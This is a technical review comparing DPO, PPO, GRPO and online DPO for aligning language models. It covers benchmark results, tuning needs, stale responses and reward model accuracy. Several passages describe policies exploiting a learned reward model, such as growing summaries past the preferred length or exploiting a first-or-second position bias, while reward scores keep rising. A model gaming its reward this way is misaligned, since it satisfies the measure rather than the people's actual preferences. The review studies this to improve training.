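Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods on two tasks. In the first, GPT-2-large was trained to continue the opening words of film reviews so that the reviews were positive, with a sentiment classifier as the gold source. Four continuations of each of 25,000 openings gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 labelled pairs. They varied the strength of the penalty for each method and measured reward and KL divergence throughout training. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL.

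They also ran PPO with the classifier's own scores in place of a reward model's, and it still did worse than DPO. When the reward is the true one, no policy can beat the exact solution of PPO's objective at the same KL, so these PPO runs must have stopped short of the optimum. A better reward model would not have fixed this, because the problem was in the optimisation.

The second task, summarising Reddit posts, used human labels. Both methods started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the labelled summaries came from a similar SFT model. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is). On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%. PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit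 posts, and the researchers had barely tuned DPO's $\beta$.

People who compared the Reddit summaries preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the margin of error would be about six points, but it is probably wider because several people judged the same pairs. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when also asked to favour concision.

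The paper's dialogue experiment is often cited alongside these results, but Rafailov and colleagues did not train a PPO model for it. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 human comparisons. They also tried a public PPO model trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. As a rough substitute for PPO, they used "best of 128", which samples 128 responses from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well as this or better.

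### PPO's lead in the 2024 studies

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) provided the missing comparison on dialogue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's preference comparisons with each method, then scored the responses with a reward model not used in training. The average score was 0.532 for the SFT policy, 0.611 for DPO and 0.718 for PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, a difference that could easily be chance. Human evaluators favoured PPO by 45 to 29, with 26 ties.

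Xu and colleagues also repeated the comparison on a helpfulness-only subset of the data. PPO scored 0.602 and DPO 0.544, which left DPO with almost no advantage over the SFT policy. Having fewer labels may hurt PPO less than DPO, but the subset is also narrower, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The paper's most dramatic results are in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. But the two methods did not train on equal labels. DPO used a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs, while PPO's reward came from running each new program against test cases. PPO therefore received a new gold judgement on every response throughout training, which no fixed label budget would allow.

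In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods on five datasets, starting from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model. For each dataset, they trained the DPO model and PPO's reward model on the same pairs and took PPO's prompts from that dataset. Four of the datasets had 60,908 pairs each, and Chatbot Arena had 20,465. They averaged scores over 11 benchmarks.

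| Dataset | Source of the labels | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on public answers | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteer users | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset) | Crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO every time, but only by 0.7 points on average. Training DPO on UltraFeedback instead of StackExchange added 4.3 points, so the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm.

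The average also combines very different results across skills. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It scored 2.3 points higher on safety, nearly all because of the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, the safety scores differed by less than a point.

Ivison and colleagues found PPO's average lead over DPO statistically significant. However, they report two scores, 62.2 and 61.7, for what they describe as the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback. That half-point gap is nearly as large as PPO's average lead, and it may reflect ordinary variation between runs. The benchmarks also measure skills such as arithmetic and coding, which the annotators' preferences reflect only in part, so a method could satisfy the annotators better and still score lower.

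### How DPO can favour a response that no label covers

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument against DPO. They prove that any policy PPO can reach by exactly optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss. They then use an example with one prompt, three possible responses and one label to show that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot reach this way.

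The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never produces $y_3$. The annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Write $a$ and $b$ for the probabilities that the policy in training gives to $y_1$ and $y_2$. The two reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{a}{b}\right) = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

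The loss depends only on the ratio of $b$ to $a$. It approaches its minimum, zero, as $b$ shrinks towards zero, whatever the value of $a$. With $\beta = 1$, two very different policies can have the same loss:

| | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (no label) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Sensible policy | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Policy that favours $y_3$ | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.010 |

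In both trained policies, $y_1$ is 99 times as likely as $y_2$. If $b$ falls to zero, the policy in the bottom row becomes the one in Xu and colleagues' example, with probability 0.1 on $y_1$, 0 on $y_2$ and 0.9 on $y_3$. Its loss is as low as possible, even though nobody has judged $y_3$, the response it usually gives.

PPO can't end up there because its best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. The reference probability of $y_3$ is zero, so it stays zero however high the reward model scores $y_3$, and putting any probability on it would make the KL penalty infinite. PPO can only divide the probability between $y_1$ and $y_2$, and nearly all of it goes to $y_1$ once the reward model scores $y_1$ far enough above $y_2$.

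The example depends on the reference policy giving $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, and Rafailov and colleagues assume this in their proof that DPO can represent any reward function. Suppose the reference policy gave $y_3$ a probability of one in a million, with $\beta = 0.1$. A reward model that scored $y_3$ about 1.5 points above $y_1$ would then lead exact PPO to the same split, 0.9 to 0.1 in favour of $y_3$. The single label can't rule out such a reward model, because its loss compares only $y_1$ with $y_2$.

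In practice PPO would have some protection even then, because it learns only from responses that the policy generates. In 60,000 samples from this reference policy, $y_3$ has only about a 6% chance of appearing at all. But PPO still depends on the reward model to score sensibly any unlabelled responses that the policy does generate. When a reward model is likely to do that is a separate theoretical question.

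Training may not reach the bad policy even though its loss is low. If each response had its own adjustable score, the DPO update would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, so the probability of $y_3$ could never grow relative to that of $y_1$. In a neural network, however, responses share parameters, so an update meant for one can raise the probability of another. Xu and colleagues saw this in a small network with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one unlabeled response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept it low.

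DPO can favour worse responses even when the labels cover every response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. When the data held 50 comparisons between the first and third responses but only five for each of the other pairs, DPO gave the best response the lowest probability, 0.21. With ten comparisons of every pair, the best response got 0.48, the highest of the three.

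### What a fair DPO baseline needs

DPO has few settings, but the best values vary. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.5 for summarisation. Ivison and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and three learning rates spanning a factor of 100. They settled on a $\beta$ of 0.01 and three passes over the data.

Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO but used one learning rate and two passes in the dialogue experiment. They tested values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2, and the score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611. That is some evidence that $\beta$ doesn't explain PPO's lead, but the lowest value they tested is five times the 0.01 that worked best for Ivison and colleagues. A fair search should cover $\beta$ from at least 0.01 to 0.5 and also vary the learning rate and number of passes.

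The labelled responses should also resemble what the starting policy writes. Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset with human judgements of both helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. After further fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses, DPO's rate rose to 71.8%, while PPO's barely changed. Much of DPO's deficit therefore came from its starting model.

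Which pairs were used for training made an even larger difference. If both responses in a pair are unsafe, DPO still makes one of them more likely relative to the other. Xu and colleagues removed these pairs, then also removed pairs with two safe responses. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, the model that the dataset's creators released. The DPO runs started from the model fine-tuned on safe responses, while the unfiltered PPO run started from the original model.

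| Pairs used for training | DPO: safe responses | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe responses | PPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 | 92.6% | +5.88 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

When only the mixed pairs were kept, DPO scored higher than PPO on both measures. PPO's reward model had learned only about safety, and refusing to answer is always safe, so the policy often refused. The paper's main results, however, compare the DPO model trained on the most heavily filtered data with the PPO model trained on all the pairs. PPO scores much higher on helpfulness in that comparison (+1.69 against −2.86), but much of the difference comes from the training data. A fair test would use the same filter for both methods or tune the filter separately for each, and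 in either case would count the discarded labels towards the budget.

### What a fair PPO baseline needs

PPO needs more tuning, and a bad setup can leave the model worse than before. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, Xu and colleagues' 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% after SFT and only 18.0% after PPO with batches of 64 responses. Three changes raised PPO's result to 44.4%:

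- **Normalised advantages (38.1%).** An advantage is the amount by which a response did better than the value model predicted. Rescaling the advantages within each batch keeps the size of the updates steady.
- **Larger batches (42.3%).** Averaging over more responses makes each update less noisy. Xu and colleagues used batches of 512 by default.
- **A moving reference policy (44.4%).** The reference slowly follows the policy in training, which relaxes the KL penalty.

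On the dialogue task, the same changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718. Even untuned PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611, so careful tuning doesn't explain PPO's lead on this task.

A large batch is not always best. Ivison and colleagues normalised advantages too, and batches of 64 worked well for them. When they generated 512 responses at a time and still updated on 64, training took 12 hours instead of 60, but the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. The later updates in each batch of 512 used responses from a slightly outdated policy.

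The KL penalty must be tuned separately, and its best value depends on the reward model. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 cut PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629 and removed most of its lead. Ivison and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter reward model worked best with a weaker penalty than the 13-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, weakening the penalty sharply reduced overall performance.

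The reward model must also stay within the label budget. Besides the reward models for their main comparison, Ivison and colleagues trained one on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs, more than four times as many as DPO had. It scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 61.0 for the one trained only on UltraFeedback, but PPO produced a slightly worse policy with it. The extra labels didn't inflate PPO's result here, but they could elsewhere, and PPO and DPO would no longer be compared under the same budget.

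A comparison of PPO and DPO should disclose the size of the reward model, even though a larger one needs no extra labels. PPO's score on UltraFeedback rose from 62.2 to 62.8 with the 70-billion-parameter reward model. A developer who can afford the larger model may well want that improvement, but it comes from a model more than five times the size of the policy, and DPO used no comparable model.

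The effect of unlabelled prompts also varies. Ivison and colleagues raised the model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, from 46% to 62% by using questions from its training set, but this required a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With ordinary UltraFeedback prompts, the best score was 58%. A broader mixture of maths, coding and general prompts slightly lowered the overall average. In a separate experiment with Llama 3 8B, adding that mixture reduced the average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT policy's 61.3.

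The table gives PPO's lead over DPO before and after each change. A shrinking lead means that the change favoured DPO.

| Change | Study and measure | PPO's lead before | PPO's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start both methods from a model fine-tuned on the dataset's safe responses | Xu and colleagues, safe responses | 44.1 points | 27.8 points |
| Double $\beta$ for both methods, from 0.1 to 0.2 | Xu and colleagues, dialogue reward | 0.107 | 0.032 |
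| Normalise advantages, enlarge batches and move the reference (PPO only) | Xu and colleagues, dialogue reward | 0.095 | 0.107 |
| Use a 70B reward model instead of a 13B one, with the same labels | Ivison and colleagues, benchmark average | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Train the 13B reward model on 260,000 labels instead of 61,000 | Ivison and colleagues, benchmark average | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
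| Add maths and coding prompts, with the 13B reward model | Ivison and colleagues, benchmark average | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |

PPO and DPO differ much more in training time than in these scores. Ivison and colleagues' PPO run on UltraFeedback took about three days, plus ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. A developer with a fixed amount of compute could therefore try several DPO settings for each PPO run.

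### Later comparisons and GRPO

PPO's 2024 lead did not hold in the most direct later test. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, PPO and GRPO on the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Rafailov and colleagues had used. GPT-5-nano then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. The table shows how often each model won on Reddit posts and on news articles, for which the models had no labels.

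| Method | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

On Reddit posts, PPO made the model worse than it was after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to PPO's known instability. A developer who saw such a result would change the settings or keep the SFT policy, so it is weak evidence of what a well-tuned PPO could do with these labels. GRPO's result deserves more weight, because GRPO improved on the SFT policy and still finished 27 points behind DPO.

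The order was the same with a second model, OLMo-3-7B, that was first fine-tuned on both Reddit and news summaries. On Reddit posts, the win rates were 87.8% for DPO, 72.5% for GRPO and 46.3% for PPO. In the Llama experiment, DPO's lead did not extend to news articles, where all three methods finished within two points of one another. Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO ten points ahead of PPO on news, so that part of the early result was not reproduced either.

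GRPO is simpler to run than PPO, but it can amplify a reward model's mistakes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that GRPO subtracts the prompt's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best one gets an advantage of (6 − 3)/1.87, or 1.6. If the scores were 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.05, the best response would still get 1.6, even though differences that small may be just noise in the reward model. RLOO, a related method that the survey also covers, compares each reward with the average of the others but skips the division, so its updates stay small when the rewards barely differ.

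Other recent evidence adds little to the comparison of DPO and PPO on the same labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that a well-tuned PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks, but it cites Xu and colleagues and another study from 2024 for this. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) trained a policy to choose configurations for AI agents and reports 85.7% on GSM8K with PPO, 81.2% with GRPO and 79.8% with DPO. Its reward came from checking whether answers were correct, so PPO and GRPO were not exposed to errors in a learned reward model. DPO also needed three times as many trials to collect its pairs.

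## Online DPO with labels from a static reward model

Offline DPO and PPO differ in their loss, their training responses and their use of a reward model, so if one does better, it is hard to tell why. Online DPO with silver labels keeps DPO's loss and the same gold labels, but the policy trains on responses it has just written, as in PPO. The developer trains a reward model on all the gold labels before policy training starts. The reward model then produces the silver labels by picking the better of each pair of new responses.

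The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also describes online preference optimisation as a bridge between offline methods and reinforcement learning, but notes that it is limited because the policy can learn only from responses it produces. If the policy never writes a good answer to a prompt, the reward model can only pick the better of two poor ones.

It isn't obvious that fresh responses should help. The reward model is trained on the same gold labels that offline DPO uses, so it has no further information about what the annotators prefer. In most reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent that tries something new gets the true reward for it.

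### Offline and online training at equal KL

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind framed the question in a 2024 study. They started with four public datasets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and Chatbot Arena. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on the human labels, then used it to relabel every training pair. Its judgements are the gold labels in this experiment.

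In the offline arm, Tang and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online arm, they used the same pairs to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then labelled the policy's fresh responses. A preference model reads both responses together and predicts the winner, instead of scoring each one separately. Online training easily exploited any remaining bias towards the first or second response, so they ran the model on each pair in both orders and combined the results.

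Both arms used the IPO loss, a close relative of DPO's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $h(y)$ is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, but IPO's reaches zero when the gap is $1/(2\beta)$ and then rises. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that gap is 5. If the gap grew from 0 at the start of training to 10, the IPO loss would fall from 0.25 to zero and return to 0.25, while DPO's would fall from 0.69 to 0.31. Tang and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to DPO, because earlier work had found that the two losses trade off KL and performance in similar ways. They didn't use PPO because it is designed for the policy's own samples, and there is no clear way to run it offline.

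Runs move away from the SFT policy at different speeds, so Tang and colleagues compared the win rates of checkpoints with the same KL divergence from that policy. The opponent was a policy trained online against the gold model itself, and the gold model determined the winners. The 2,048 prompts came from the training set, so the win rates don't measure performance on unfamiliar prompts.

In both arms, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. The online arm generally did better at the same KL, and its best checkpoint beat the offline arm's best on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two.

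Online training outperformed offline training despite less tuning. It used one configuration for 4,000 steps, while the offline results combine runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and either 4,000 or 20,000 steps. But the online policy had to generate 128,000 pairs of responses, in batches of 32, whereas the offline policy generated none.

### Possible causes of the gap

An online run produces a much wider variety of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this variety explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and its silver label from an online run, then trained a new policy offline on the saved pairs. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, because the same starting model received the same updates. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary offline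 data.

The shuffled data had the same responses, labels and preference model, so the gap must come from the order of the pairs. With shuffling, the policy sees some pairs from the end of the run early in training, when they are unlike anything it would write, and some pairs from the start late in training, when it would no longer write them. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped once the data was shuffled enough. On Chatbot Arena, however, the offline policy stayed close to the online one even with full shuffling.

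In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain online DPO's advantage by how the "coverage" of the policy's own samples changes during training. This only appears to contradict this result, because their explanation doesn't concern the variety of responses in the whole dataset. For a simple class of policies, they prove that online DPO converges exponentially in the number of rounds if the batches are large enough, while any method restricted to samples from the initial policy is slower. Their proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so it doesn't account for the mistakes of a learned reward model.

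High-quality pairs generated by the finished online policy did not close the gap either. In theory, the best policy under the IPO loss should improve on whichever policy generated the data. Tang and colleagues suggest that the theory fails here because it assumes every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data, while a trained policy produces only a narrow range of responses.

They also tried pairs with a larger difference in quality, each with one response from step 800 of the online run and one from step 4,000, but these did not help. Pairing the step-800 response with one from the SFT policy worked better, about as well as the original dataset, whose responses also resemble the SFT policy's. Pairs like these are close to what the policy would write at the start of training, so it can make at least one solid improvement before its responses stop resembling them. A developer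 who has to collect all the labels in advance should therefore include the SFT policy's own responses.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) puts more weight on the quality of the chosen responses, but it analyses a setup in which those responses stay fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current policy. In that setup, DPO is little more than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so fresh rejected responses may add little if the chosen ones are mediocre. In ordinary online DPO, the current policy generates both responses, so the chosen ones can improve as the policy does.

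Tang and colleagues' offline policies ranked responses more accurately than the online policies but wrote worse ones, so poor ranking does not seem to explain the gap. Judged by their implicit rewards, the offline policies learned to order 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed around or just below 50%, no better than guessing. Separate preference models of the same size reached 70–90% on their training data.

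A policy can get better at classifying responses without getting better at writing them, because it can widen the gap in probability between two responses while making both less likely. In these experiments, all the policies became less likely to write the dataset's preferred responses, and the drop was steepest for the policies trained offline. Online training adjusts the probabilities of responses that the policy is already likely to write, so each update has a more direct effect on its output.

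To check whether lowering the probability of the rejected response was the problem, Tang and colleagues tried a "best-of-2" loss, which fine-tunes the policy on the better response and ignores the other. Online training still did better than offline training in general, but the two were about equal on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, offline training on the shuffled pairs also matched the online run, which suggests that the order of the data matters most when the loss lowers the probability of some responses.

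Larger policies narrowed the gap between offline and online training but did not close it. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same preference model. On two of the three tasks they compared, the larger policies got much closer to the online result when they trained offline on the shuffled online pairs. The gap shrank more slowly with ordinary offline data. Larger policies may be less affected by out-of-date responses.

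### How stale the responses can be

Generating new responses after every update is slow, so a developer may prefer to generate many at once. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects performance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and generated responses with a separate copy of the model. They refreshed the copy with the latest weights after every update in fully online training, every 5, 10 or 100 updates in "semi-online" training, and never in offline training.

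For chat, they used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. A public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. The offline arm used the same reward model, so this experiment isolates the effect of using fresh responses. It doesn't compare methods under a label budget, because nobody counted the labels used to train Athene-RM-8B, though all the arms benefited from them equally. The table shows results on two chat benchmarks, judged by GPT-4o, and the accuracy of models trained separately on mathematics problems.

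| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | ArenaHard score | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | Unstable | Unstable | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 | 58.5 | 49.8 | Not reported |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

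Refreshing the responses every ten updates captured most of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval. On ArenaHard it left a gap of seven points, which is larger than the margins of error. The gap was less than a point (59.4 against 60.1) when an older GPT-4 model judged the same benchmark, so it may be due more to the judge than to stale responses. The comparison with GRPO also depended on the judge. On ArenaHard, GRPO scored four points higher than online DPO under GPT-4o and five points lower under the older model. With the same reward model and fresh responses, neither the DPO loss nor the GRPO loss was clearly better.

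Much staler responses seem to work in the mathematics experiment, but that comparison is harder to interpret. A program checked each answer, so the labels had no errors from a learned reward model. The online and semi-online DPO runs also updated the reference policy whenever they refreshed the responses, while the offline run kept it fixed, so some of the five-point gap could come from the moving reference. In the chat experiment, all the runs kept the original reference.

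Online DPO on chat prompts alone improved chat performance but lowered the model's Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Responses also grew longer during training, probably because Athene-RM-8B gives longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing checkpoints by a length-adjusted score, and their AlpacaEval results also correct for length.

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also tested how stale responses affect PPO. The experiments used Reddit summaries, a 410-million-parameter policy and a static reward model trained on labels from a larger gold model. Responses were generated for $N$ updates at a time, so the last update in each batch used responses from a policy that was $N-1$ updates old. PPO did best at $N = 1$, similarly at $N = 2$, and worse as $N$ rose further. Online DPO was much less affected by staleness and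 was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$.

The number of responses per prompt, two for online DPO and one for their PPO, probably doesn't explain the difference, because best-of-2 fine-tuning also starts from two responses and performed poorly on stale data. That result seems at odds with Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffling did no harm under a similar loss. Larger policies were less affected by stale data, and at 2.8 billion parameters even $N = 64$ came close to the best result. Using a larger reward model did not have this effect.

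PPO and GRPO are more sensitive to stale data partly because they correct for old responses by reweighting them. Each response's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If a response's log-probability has risen by 3 since it was generated, its weight is $e^3$, or about 20. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that with very stale data, a few heavily weighted responses dominate each update. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO lost accuracy on reasoning benchmarks when the responses were 16 updates old, and collapsed at 32. Both papers propose corrections that make stale data usable. DPO's loss has no such weights because it makes no assumption about which policy generated the pair.

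The number of updates is only a rough measure of staleness, because a higher learning rate moves the policy further with each update. Still, training on responses that are one update old seems to do almost no harm. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with online DPO twice, once on fresh responses and once with some processors generating responses while others trained on the previous batch. Both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, and the second took 38% less time to train.

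### Why a static reward model loses accuracy

Fresh responses keep the training data close to the policy but move it away from the reward model's training data. Suppose annotators prefer summaries closer to 50 words, and the SFT policy writes summaries of 20 to 50 words. A simple reward model might learn that longer is better. That rule orders every labelled pair correctly, so online DPO trains the policy to write longer summaries. Once the policy's summaries range evenly from 40 to 60 words, the rule is right only half the time. Between 60 and 90 words, it is always wrong. The reward model's scores keep rising while the summaries get worse, because online DPO is now training on pairs with the labels reversed.

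More labels on the SFT policy's summaries wouldn't help, because the rule already fits them perfectly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this argument more generally. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in its data. A different approximation is generally best for the responses the policy writes later. PPO may therefore never reach the best policy, even with unlimited labels on the SFT policy's responses. The KL penalty reduces this problem but also limits how far the policy can improve.

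Tang and colleagues compared the preference model's choices with the gold model's on pairs from successive stages of an online run. The preference model's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original dataset, although it generally remained well above that of the policies' implicit rewards. Singhal and colleagues observed a similar decline.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to repair the reward model without buying new labels. They paused PPO, retrained the reward model on the original pairs, and gave more weight to pairs that had become likelier under the current policy:

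$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If each response in a pair has become three times as likely, the pair's weight is 9. The gold labels came from a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, which also determined the final win rates against reference summaries.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
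| SFT only | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Offline DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% |
| PPO, static reward model | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% |
| PPO, reward model retrained twice on the same labels | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% |

The improvement over ordinary PPO is large, but most of it may come from updating the reference policy, which Ackermann and colleagues set to the current policy each time they retrained the reward model. In a single run with the 1-billion-parameter model, updating the reference alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and adding the retrained reward models raised it to 71.7%. The weights used in retraining were also close to uniform. To reduce noise, they raised each weight to the power of 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times less likely still counted almost 99% as much. Their ablations don't include a reward model retrained without weights, which would show how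 much the weighting contributed.

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), PPO learned faster when the reward model kept adapting to the policy's latest responses, which offers some further support for the mechanism. But a static reward model doesn't always fail. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy through 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with no sign that the policy had found answers whose reward was too high. However, those tasks had definite right answers, and 100 steps is a short run.

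The ranking also depends on the size of the label budget. The results in the table above come from reward models trained on about 278,000 gold-labelled pairs. When Ackermann and colleagues reduced the number of pairs, offline DPO overtook the methods that train on fresh responses. A reward model trained on too few labels may be unreliable even before the policy starts to change.

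## Why a reward model can get more out of the same labels

Online DPO with silver labels often beats offline DPO, even though both get all their information about the annotators from the same gold labels.

A result from information theory limits what the silver labels can add. Write $H$ for the annotators' preferences, $G$ for the gold labels and $S$ for the silver labels. The mutual information $I(H;G)$ measures how much $G$ reveals about $H$. Since the silver labels depend on the annotators only through the gold labels, the data processing inequality gives

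$$I(H;S) \le I(H;G)$$

A label is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit of information. A set of 3,000 gold labels carries at most 3,000 bits about the annotators, and 30,000 silver labels from a reward model trained on them can't carry more than that in total. The silver labels normally carry less, because the reward model loses some detail when it fits the gold labels.

The inequality limits how much information the labels contain, but training methods can differ in how well they use it. The advantage of silver labels has to come from that difference.

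### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, training a policy through a reward model gives the same result as training it directly on the preference labels. Their theorem assumes that each stage of training finds the exact optimum, and that this optimum is unique. It also assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scoring functions, where the policy scores a response by its log-probability. The simplest version of the theorem leaves out the reference policy and instead rewards the policy for varied outputs (high entropy).

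The proof has two steps. First, offline training fits the policy's log-probabilities and reward model training fits scores, both to the same labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. Because both search the same set of functions, they find the same one, so the reward model's score $r(y)$ for each response equals the offline policy's log-probability. Second, the next stage of training looks for the best policy under those scores. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, that policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so it is the same as the offline policy.

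Suppose offline training gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward model learns the logarithms of these numbers, which are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Reinforcement learning exponentiates them and recovers the original probabilities.

A second version of the theorem adds back the reference policy and shows that two-stage training matches DPO if the policy class contains the best possible policies. Both versions hold regardless of how many labels there are or which responses they cover. If the methods perform differently in practice, at least one assumption must be false.

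### A controlled comparison on summaries

Swamy and colleagues then compared the methods on Reddit summaries, using Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the offline DPO policy and the reward model on the same set of about 93,000 human-labelled pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The reward model differed from the policy only in its final layer, which produced a single score.

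For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top and bottom summaries as the preferred and rejected responses. Both arms used the DPO loss and the same number of updates. They used GPT-4o to judge the results on 600 test prompts and repeated training with three random seeds.

Online DPO clearly beat the offline baseline, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller and smaller fractions of the labels. The baseline was reasonably strong. The researchers spent a lot of time tuning it, and it scored well above offline DPO in earlier work.

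They also ran a round of online DPO starting from the finished offline policy. This beat a second pass of offline DPO over the gold labels with the same total number of updates. The extra round also improved the policy on a measure that combines fit to the preference data with closeness to the reference policy. That measure doesn't involve GPT-4o, so bias in GPT-4o's judgments can't fully explain the improvement.

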